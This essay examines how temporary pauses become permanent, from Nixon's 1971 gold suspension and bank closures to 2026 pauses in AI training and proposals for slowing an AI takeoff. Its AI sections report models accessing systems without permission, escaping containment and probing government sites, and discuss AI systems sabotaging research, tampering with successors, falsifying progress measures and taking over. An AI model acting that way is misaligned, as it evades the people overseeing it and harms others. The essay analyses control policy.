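On 15 August 1971, President Richard Nixon announced that he had ordered his Treasury secretary to "suspend temporarily" the dollar's convertibility into gold. Until then, foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. By that summer, they held several times as many dollars as the gold could cover.

Nixon announced two other temporary measures in the same speech. One was a 10% surcharge on imports, meant to push other countries into raising the value of their currencies. He removed it after they agreed to do so in December. The other was a 90-day freeze on wages and prices. The freeze ended on time, but other controls replaced it, and some lasted until 1974. The suspension of gold payments had no end date and no clear condition for ending. By March 1973, the major currencies were floating against one another, and the system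 that gold payments had been part of no longer existed.

Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had argued that weekend for trying the other measures first and continuing to pay out gold. This would have kept more choices open, because Washington could always stop paying later, whereas if it stopped and then resumed, foreign governments would have every reason to ask for gold on the first morning. Nixon's advisers also had little reason to plan for resuming payments, since several of them wanted a cheaper dollar more than they wanted the old system back. The suspension may well have been sensible as a permanent decision, but it was a poor way to buy time, and probably not everyone who called it temporary believed it was.

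When a government restricts withdrawals, some people still want their money, and it can't safely lift the restriction until it has paid them, reassured them or made them accept a loss. In 1933, American officials had enough cash ready to pay everyone, and most of those waiting decided not to withdraw.

Iceland's three largest banks failed within a week in October 2008, and in November the government stopped investors from exchanging krónur for foreign currency and taking it abroad. Foreign investors and the failed banks' creditors held so many claims in krónur that the currency would probably have collapsed again if they had all left at once. In 2015, the government gave the creditors a choice between paying a 39% tax and handing over part of their Icelandic assets. With that settled, it lifted nearly all of these capital controls in March 2017.

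| | How long the banks were closed | What remained afterward |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933 | One week for the first to reopen | A ban on most private gold holdings, until the end of 1974 |
| Iceland, 2008 | Domestic branches stayed open | Controls on moving money abroad, for over eight years |
| Cyprus, 2013 | 12 days | Limits on withdrawals and transfers, the last of them for two years |
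| Greece, 2015 | Three weeks | Limits on withdrawals and transfers, the last of them for four years |

The bank closures were all short, while the lesser restrictions lasted for years. Closed banks hurt nearly everyone within days, so politicians can't leave them shut. Limits on moving money abroad mostly hurt importers, investors and people with large savings, and they can benefit a government. For example, Icelandic pension funds that couldn't invest abroad had to put more of their money into assets at home, including government debt. A mild pause may therefore be more likely than a harsh one to become permanent. If so, that counts against the usual advice to choose the mildest step available.

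Cyprus and Greece make a closer comparison, because both used the euro and both closed their banks during negotiations over a rescue. Banks in both countries depended on emergency lending that the European Central Bank had to approve. In Greece, the central bank's refusal to raise the limit on this lending led directly to the closure. Unlike Roosevelt, neither government could promise depositors unlimited cash, which helps explain why both kept limits on withdrawals after the banks reopened.

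Cyprus lifted its restrictions in half the time Greece took. It had settled the worst losses before its banks reopened, by closing one large bank and making big depositors at another pay for its rescue. In August 2013, it published a plan that set a condition for each stage of lifting the controls. Greece reopened its banks before it had signed its new loan agreement, and people kept worrying that it might leave the euro. It's impossible to tell from two countries how much the Cypriot plan helped, and settling the losses probably mattered more. Even so, Cyprus took about two years to lift restrictions that were first supposed to last seven days.

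In all these cases, officials could have noticed the danger by measuring the queue waiting for the pause to end. If the queue isn't shrinking, the pause isn't getting any easier to end. After the United States stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, foreign governments' holdings of dollars kept growing.

#### Do expiry dates help?

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that such laws are useful against newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and decide again when they know more. This is an option-value argument applied to law. An expiry clause also puts the burden on the law's supporters, who must win another vote to keep it, whereas opponents can end it by preventing that vote.

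Legislatures often renew temporary emergency measures or make them permanent. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974. Parliament kept renewing and re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 of its surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

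There are exceptions. In 2007, Canada's parliament voted 159 to 124 against renewing two police powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law, though it brought similar powers back six years later. In the United States, Congress had left two PATRIOT Act powers temporary. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave legislators an occasion to act on what Snowden had revealed.

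American states tried expiry dates on a larger scale. From 1976, about three dozen passed "sunset" laws, under which government agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Within about fifteen years, roughly a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that expiry dates on tax breaks suit politicians and lobbyists, who can bargain over the breaks again at every renewal.

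Most of this evidence comes from case histories, so it is hard to know how long the same measures would have lasted without an expiry date. Iceland's experience suggests a more basic limit, that an expiry date can force a vote but only preparation can make it safe to end the measure. The country's first law on capital controls was due to expire after about two years. Parliament postponed the date more than once and removed it in 2013, because letting the controls lapse while investors were still waiting to take their money out would have been reckless.

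### When waiting becomes avoidance

The psychologists Nicola Power and Laurence Alison use the term "decision inertia" for deliberation that goes on after it has stopped being useful. For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017), they interviewed about thirty experienced commanders from British police, fire and ambulance services. Each described a difficult incident and then went back over the choices in it. Commanders got stuck when every option looked bad, and they kept returning to what might go wrong if they acted or if they didn't, which can look like careful thought from the outside.

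An earlier study, *Decision Inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015), observed people at work instead of relying on their memories. It followed 194 participants from 14 agencies through a two-day simulated disaster and recorded who communicated with whom and about what. Five experts then identified the turning points. When a problem involved several agencies and had no time limit or shared overall goal, people talked less with other agencies and more within their own. They also kept asking for information they didn't need. Because there was only one exercise and no comparison group, the study can't show which of the three conditions mattered most, but the lack of a time limit is the easiest to fix.

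Laboratory experiments can separate causes more cleanly, though the stakes are usually much smaller. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered one good CD player at a low price, 34% said they would wait and learn more about the alternatives. When it also offered a better player at a higher but still attractive price, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was plainly inferior, only 24% did. People were more likely to say they would wait when they had no easy reason to prefer one option to another, not simply when they had more options.

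Professionals do this as well. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Shafir found that doctors were less likely to prescribe any drug when they had two reasonable options instead of one. They sent family doctors in Ontario the case of a patient with a painful hip who was about to see a surgeon, and 287 replied. When there was one drug the patient had not yet tried, 53% of the doctors made the referral without prescribing it. When there were two, 72% made the referral without prescribing either.

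Another experiment by Tversky and Shafir, reported in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), comes closest to testing whether people understand option value. About 200 students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could either buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days.

| What the students knew | Buy now | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
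|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| They would learn the result in two days | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most of the students who knew they had passed wanted the holiday, and so did most of those who knew they had failed. Yet when the result was still to come, most paid to wait for it. For many of them, the result could not have changed the decision, so the option they were buying was worth nothing. Tversky and Shafir suggest that the students wanted a reason to go. Someone who has passed can celebrate and someone who has failed can recover, but someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason. Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a much larger sample and found the same pattern, although a related gambling experiment from the original paper did not replicate.

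A leader with a country to answer to needs reasons even more than a student does, and waiting for a report provides one.

The response to the Manchester Arena bombing shows how waiting can go wrong even when no one is lazy or indifferent. The bomb exploded at 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017 and killed 22 people. The fire officer on duty feared a gunman might still be at large, so he sent crews to a station about three miles away instead of straight to the arena. He phoned the police commander to find out more but couldn't get through. The first fire crews reached the arena two hours and six minutes after the explosion, although police officers and paramedics had been treating people there for most of that time.

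It made sense to ask whether there was a gunman, and waiting briefly for the answer was defensible. But the answer depended on one overloaded telephone line, and nobody had decided what the crews should do if it stayed busy. After the first few unanswered calls, the officer could have noticed that he was no longer learning anything.

### Telling a pause with a purpose from one without

An observer should ask what question leaders want answered, who is working on it, when the answer is due, and what happens by default if no answer comes.

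| | Question | Who was working on it | Date | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of Cuba | Has work at the missile sites stopped? | Photo analysts | Within days | None agreed |
| US bank holiday | Which banks can open? | Examiners and Treasury officials | Four days, then open | A bank stays closed until officials approve it |
| Gold suspension | None that would restore gold payments | Negotiators, on exchange rates | None | Suspension continues |
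| Manchester fire crews | Is there still a gunman? | One officer with a telephone | None | Crews keep waiting |

The question a delay is meant to answer has to be narrow enough for someone to answer. One photograph can show whether crews have stopped pouring concrete, but someone asked whether "the situation is improving" can always ask for another week. The person working on the question should have no other urgent job. The deadline should be based on how long the work takes, and a second postponement should be treated with much more suspicion than the first.

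The default, meaning what happens if no further decision is made, is the part of a pause that people most often leave out. If nobody chooses one, the pause continues by default. A reasonable starting point is what leaders would do today if they knew no more information was coming, adjusted for anything the wait will make harder.

Automatic defaults also carry risks. If outsiders know the default and the date, they may rush to act first, as traders may do near a circuit breaker's threshold. And an air strike should not go ahead because a report was late. For a step that can't be undone, a safer default is a meeting at a fixed hour where the leader must either order the step or say what another day of waiting is for.

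## Pauses in AI development so far

Before 2026, pausing AI development was mostly a subject of debate. Between June and December of that year, two leading AI companies stopped or delayed parts of their work, and the US government made one of them take two models off the market. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause that August as the first time OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had halted any part of its development over safety. OpenAI's pauses came after its models had accessed computer systems without permission and a new model had shown signs of being dangerously good at hacking.

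None of these pauses stopped a whole company, let alone the industry, but they show what a developer is willing to stop, how quickly it can do so and how it uses the time.

### Which steps can be undone

Delaying a training run is the easiest step to undo, because the company can start the run later. The company loses time and some of its lead over competitors, but it can usually use the chips for other work in the meantime.

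Stopping a training run is nearly as easy. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so they can resume from the latest copy if they still trust it. But stopping a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring system detects a problem, and that stopping the request won't undo it.

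Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and answer requests over the internet. The developer can refuse certain requests or limit access to approved customers, and can lift these restrictions the same day. It can also withdraw the model and bring it back later, because it still has the weights. A withdrawal is harder to reverse for customers who built products on the model, and some may not come back. The developer also can't recall answers that people have already saved.

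A company that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. The finding stays secret only until someone else makes the same discovery.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Every copy works as well as the original, and people who have one can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. They can also train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can offer a safer version but can't make anyone switch. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted them for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. A licence or a court order may still restrain companies that obey the law, but it will do little to stop the people a developer has most reason to fear.

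Publishing weights can still be reasonable when a model is weak, because the weights can do little harm and researchers and small companies benefit from having them. But publication can't be undone, so a developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is has good reason to test it first, even if that takes three months. Theft can't be undone either, so the same reasoning supports a temporary delay to secure the weights.

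### What OpenAI stopped over the summer

OpenAI's own posts describe several overlapping pauses over the summer, though news reports often describe a single two-week stop. The table also includes the September pause for comparison. "RL" in the table stands for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Astra was a model OpenAI had not yet released.

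| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, right after an incident | Research runs in which its top models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Research runs without those abilities | A review of each kind of work |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | Meeting the rules |
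| Announced 18 August | RL on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller-scale training and testing | None stated beyond the two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned RL run, with no end date | Smaller-scale training and testing | More evidence that the models were aligned |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Confirmed fixes and more simulated attacks |

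OpenAI had set the trigger for the August stop on Astra in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. According to Fortune, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given Astra's latest test results, the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

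Unlike the number a stock exchange publishes for anyone to watch, OpenAI's trigger depended on its staff and outside experts interpreting test results, so nobody else could have said on 6 August whether Astra had crossed the line. The company did at least choose a cautious reading, since "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than "has reached". This turned out to be sensible, because less than four weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

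The stated reasons varied slightly depending on who was speaking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the July incident and Astra's hacking ability, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a more worrying reason in an interview quoted by thezvi: unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Better-sealed computers would do much to address the hacking risk, but misalignment also requires better training. Nobody can say how long that will take, which may be why the largest run had no restart date.

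OpenAI used the pause mainly to prepare. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring to all RL training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Altman said the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. The monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and this extra computing continues after the pause ends.

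The pause applied to only one company. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

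This is the Halt in Belgrade problem again, and it's a serious objection to a long pause by one company. It is a much weaker objection to a two-week pause to work on security, because a developer that can't contain its own model has a reason to stop even if its rivals don't.

### The September pause

On 20 September, another incident led OpenAI to pause again, this time more broadly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools.

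The public heard about OpenAI's pause on Friday, 25 September. The Associated Press story in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to the same day, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. OpenAI's later account dates the pause from 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the later account is right, the most important pause in AI development up to then had been under way for five days before the public heard about it.

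OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as new problems came up. Before restarting, it planned to confirm that its fixes worked and to run more simulated attacks on its own systems. It added blocks in two independent layers, so that a failure in one wouldn't let a model out. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier RL run is safe before continuing it. The term "safety case" comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and means a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence.

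Training resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier models. The pause became permanent for the model involved in the incident, because OpenAI decided to start a fresh run with better alignment training. A saved copy makes a pause reversible only if the developer still wants to use it.

OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that test AI systems for safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. This suggests that OpenAI's own confidence was a weak condition for ending the pause, though it doesn't prove that the company restarted too soon, since testers who look hard for flaws usually find some. Waiting for the outside testers to finish would have been a better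 condition, though it would have made the pause longer.

### How long a halt takes

OpenAI had set itself targets in August, so there is something to compare the September response with.

| | Target in August | 20 September | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern | Within 15 minutes | |
| A person responds | | 3 minutes after the alert | |
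| Halt | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | About 2.5 hours later, by hand | Model output stops within 35 seconds of the decision |

In September, someone saw the alert within minutes, so faster detection would have made little difference. The halt took about two and a half hours, rather than the half hour staff were supposed to have, because an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued until someone stopped it manually.

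OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system the company built to fix this. It tracks every research job that runs a model and can cut off the output centrally, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. This is the right default for research, because an unnecessary halt only wastes some computing time, while a model that keeps running after its off switch fails could do irreversible damage.

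The 35 seconds covers only the time after someone decides to intervene, so it isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours. If staff waited 15 minutes for the alert and then took the full half hour to rule out a false alarm, a run would still last about 45 minutes. OpenAI has removed that wait for one important case. If monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and calls the security team.

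Even 35 seconds can be a long time when many copies of a model work together. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. In 35 seconds, a group that size does as much work as one agent does in about four days. The company says the delay comes from how its system stores permission checks, and is trying to reduce it to zero.

### Anthropic's delay, hold and wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving it to January. Smaller-scale research continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if the work on security and alignment needed longer.

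Because Anthropic paused without an emergency, it could choose the moment and plan the work, whereas OpenAI had to investigate a failure and repair its systems at the same time. But without an incident, there is no obvious point at which the problem is solved. The pause will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic has not publicly set a standard of security or alignment that would let the run begin. If the work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and accepting the work as sufficient, and competitors will put pressure on it to go ahead.

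Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead. The company loses less of its lead if it keeps improving its methods during the delay, but then the delay also slows AI progress less.

Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This keeps hackers and would-be bomb makers away from the models, as long as nobody steals the weights. It does little to reduce risks inside the company, where staff can keep using models the public has never seen. A long hold could therefore leave outsiders knowing less about how far AI has advanced.

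The third measure addresses part of that gap. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Nobody knows a new model well in its first two weeks, and if it has a hidden fault, using it to build its successor could pass the fault on. The company describes the wait as an experiment. It resembles a circuit breaker more than any other pause in this section does, because it starts when training ends and lasts a fixed time, so nobody has to make the hard decision to call it. It also has a similar weakness, which is that the 14 days will end whatever the tests find, so someone needs the authority to keep a worrying model out of research on day 15.

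### Two models withdrawn by order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system, although the government says it requires no licences.

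This is the only pause described here that a developer could not end by itself. A government can stop a company that would rather continue, and it could in principle stop all the leading American companies at once. That would address much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. The withdrawal also showed how quickly the government can act using a law written for another purpose.

Companies can't easily plan for export controls used this way, because they don't know what would trigger an order or what would lift it. Two months later, officials briefed selected companies on a framework for testing models before release. Axios reports that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn from one. Without those details, a review has no clear exit condition, and a developer might rush to release a model before anyone asks to see it, as depositors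 hurried to the bank when they expected a closure.

The order worked only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights. It would have done nothing about copies abroad.

### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

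The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December announced no pause. The companies said they had promptly reported the encryption flaws their models had found and were consulting the government on what to disclose and when. They defended testing their models on cryptography, arguing that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

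Pausing the research would have delayed further discoveries, while restricting the findings limits who can use the discoveries already made. Restricting the findings keeps more choices open, because the companies can still release the details later, when fewer systems depend on the weak encryption.

The weaknesses may not stay secret. The companies found them separately, within months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory with a strong enough model could find them too. According to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar argument against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), though she wants careful disclosure. If others will find the weaknesses anyway, a pause by two American companies mainly deprives defenders of a warning.

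The outcome therefore depends on how much defenders can do before someone else finds the flaws. The companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had planned to finish in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027. Other organizations will probably take longer. Even a complete switch might not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, if the flaws affect the encryption used for them.

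The public warnings have also revealed to anyone searching for the weaknesses that they exist, that current AI models can find them and that they lie in the underlying mathematics. Officials could hardly have urged everyone to switch without giving a reason, but they could have agreed on the wording. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies have not named the affected encryption methods, so outsiders can't judge which warning was more accurate.

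### How the pauses compare

The table is based on the four questions about reversibility drawn from Kennedy's quarantine. Most of these pauses had no opponent who had to back down, so the question of whether the other side can retreat is replaced by whether other people could go along with the pause without losing too much. The table also includes a fifth question, about outside checks.

| | Can whoever ordered it end it? | Does a harsher step stay available? | Can others go along? | What gets worse meanwhile? | Could outsiders check? |
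|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Yes | Yes, as September showed | Rivals could, but Anthropic declined | Its lead shrinks | Barely, since it gave no dates for the two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Yes | Yes | Rivals could, at some loss | Its lead shrinks | Partly, through METR and Redwood |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Yes | Yes, a longer delay | Rivals could, at some loss | Its lead shrinks | Only people with inside access |
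| Commerce Department order | Yes, but Anthropic couldn't | Yes | Customers had to switch models | Customers lose useful tools | Yes, for public access |
| Withheld cryptography findings | Yes, by publishing | Yes, a research pause | Users can change encryption, slowly | Others may find the flaws | No |

All five steps do well on the first two questions, but a company that can end its pause whenever it likes can also end it too early. The ease of restarting gives a pause its option value but makes it less convincing to a rival deciding whether to join.

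Joining a pause may also carry legal risks. In September, Altman supported a call by Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court might have trouble telling a joint safety pause from such an agreement. A government order to pause would avoid much of this problem.

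The last column shows the weakest part of the record. Customers can tell within seconds whether a hosted model is still responding, but they can't see a training run. Kennedy could send a plane to check whether construction had stopped, but a photograph of a data center shows only a large building with cooling equipment. Even the building's electricity use may not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

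Outsiders therefore need people inside the company. METR and Redwood Research wrote their own reports on OpenAI's July incident, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who can see the schedule of computing jobs could confirm that a run hasn't started. But Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know that the evaluators could stay and speak publicly if Anthropic changed its mind.

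## What a pause could buy during an AI takeoff

The 1,224 AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement asking for the option to buy time, were unrepresentative of the industry. According to a tally that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. But the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

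The statement called for the option to pause, not for a pause itself, so people could sign it without agreeing that AI was already moving too fast. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was too soft. He welcomed its admission that society may need to buy time, but doubted that better security or oversight would help once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. Anyone proposing a pause has to answer this objection, because extra time is of little use unless people know what to do with it.

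By December there were several detailed proposals for slowing a takeoff, along with estimates of how much time they would buy.

### Four ways to slow a takeoff

A waiting period, like the 14-day one Anthropic is trying, keeps a newly trained model out of research on future models for a fixed number of days. Staff can still test the model and customers can use it, but researchers must use older ones. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own waiting period could also get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

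Others want a much longer wait. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests nine months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A long wait would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also see new models before they started speeding up research inside the company. Auditors enforcing the rule would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

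A waiting period is only partly like a stock market circuit breaker, which stops all trading, because it lets research continue with slightly older tools. A company could try to avoid the waiting period by making many improvements, each too small to trigger it.

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how it could work. The company logs every job on its chips and classifies each by whether it advances capabilities. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

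Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and companies would have a reason to blur the distinction. The AI Futures Project's August proposal addresses this by requiring companies to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that slipped capability research into this share would be using its own computing power to help its competitors.

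Cheating would still be a problem. In a fuller version of the compute cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic checks aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares slowing AI to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic. A compute cap resembles a lockdown in that it reduces a growth rate and officials could tighten or relax it in stages, as Austin did with its lockdown. A cap should be easier on businesses, because AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But Austin's officials could track the epidemic by counting hospital admissions, while officials tracking AI progress might have to rely on measures that AI companies or the AI systems themselves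 have reason to falsify.

The third approach blocks any model that lacks a convincing safety case, the structured argument that OpenAI proposed in September. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it addresses their concerns. In principle this is the most precise approach, because it rewards a company for making its models safer and not just for going slowly. For example, if staff catch a model trying to tamper with its successor, they need to withdraw it. Working more slowly with the same model would help much less.

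Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under great pressure to approve. In the AI Futures Project's own example of such a system, the rule would let each of three leading companies add roughly a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month, for a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. The group calls this enormously high, and proposes the rule only because, in the same example, it puts the risk of going at full speed at 75%.

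Safety cases resemble the bank review of 1933, but approving a model that then escaped human control would be an irreversible mistake, unlike reopening a weak bank, which Roosevelt's officials could correct.

The last approach is an international halt. Within one country, the simplest halt would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. Countries that don't trust each other would find this harder to check, and the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to shut down most of its AI chips until inspectors had better methods. An international agreement could buy years, potentially decades, whereas the group expects a pause by the United States alone to buy about a year at most.

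The closest precedent for an AI halt is U Thant's request during the Cuban missile crisis that both sides hold back at the same time. The pause he proposed covered ships that both navies could see, and it had to last only days. Negotiators of an AI halt would have to account for chips that a government might hide, and keep the deal going through several changes of leadership.

### How much time they would buy

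The AI Futures Project models how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. Using this model, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Waiting periods produce longer delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate their effect on when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives. The table combines these results with Lifland's.

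| Waiting period, kept up throughout the takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A compute cap would buy more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year.

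Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90 day period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

The dates underneath them are just as uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts as July 2027. It also describes a variant in which AI systems are slower to develop the kinds of research judgment that are hard to test. This one change moves the date from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, or four times the longest delay in the table.

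### Why stopping one activity delays so little

A company that can't use its newest model for research still has the one before it, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, researchers get 14 days of work done at the old speed, which would have taken 7 days at the new speed. The wait therefore costs 7 days. In general, the delay from one wait is

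w × (1 − old speed / new speed)

where w is the length of the wait. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 14-day wait costs little more than a day.

Each new model adds another delay. If six successive models each doubled the speed of research, the waiting periods would set research back 42 days in total. Near the end of a fast takeoff, new models might be ready more often than every 14 days, and researchers would then be several versions behind. This probably explains why the delays in the table are longer for the later milestones. A waiting period therefore has the most effect in a fast takeoff, when people most need it. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to oppose the rule, since they should expect it to cause little delay.

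In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He guesses, optimistically, that six more generations of models will follow once AI systems start improving themselves. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, that would add only 12 weeks in total.

Delaying a pretraining run does less because the delay happens only once and nearly all other work continues. When Anthropic's big run starts in January, it can use whatever researchers have found in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even triple its estimate would be about a week.

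A compute cap is harder to work around. Experiments, training runs and the AI systems that help with research all need computing power, so a cap slows them all. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that having both would be best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more as the takeoff sped up.

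### What people would learn

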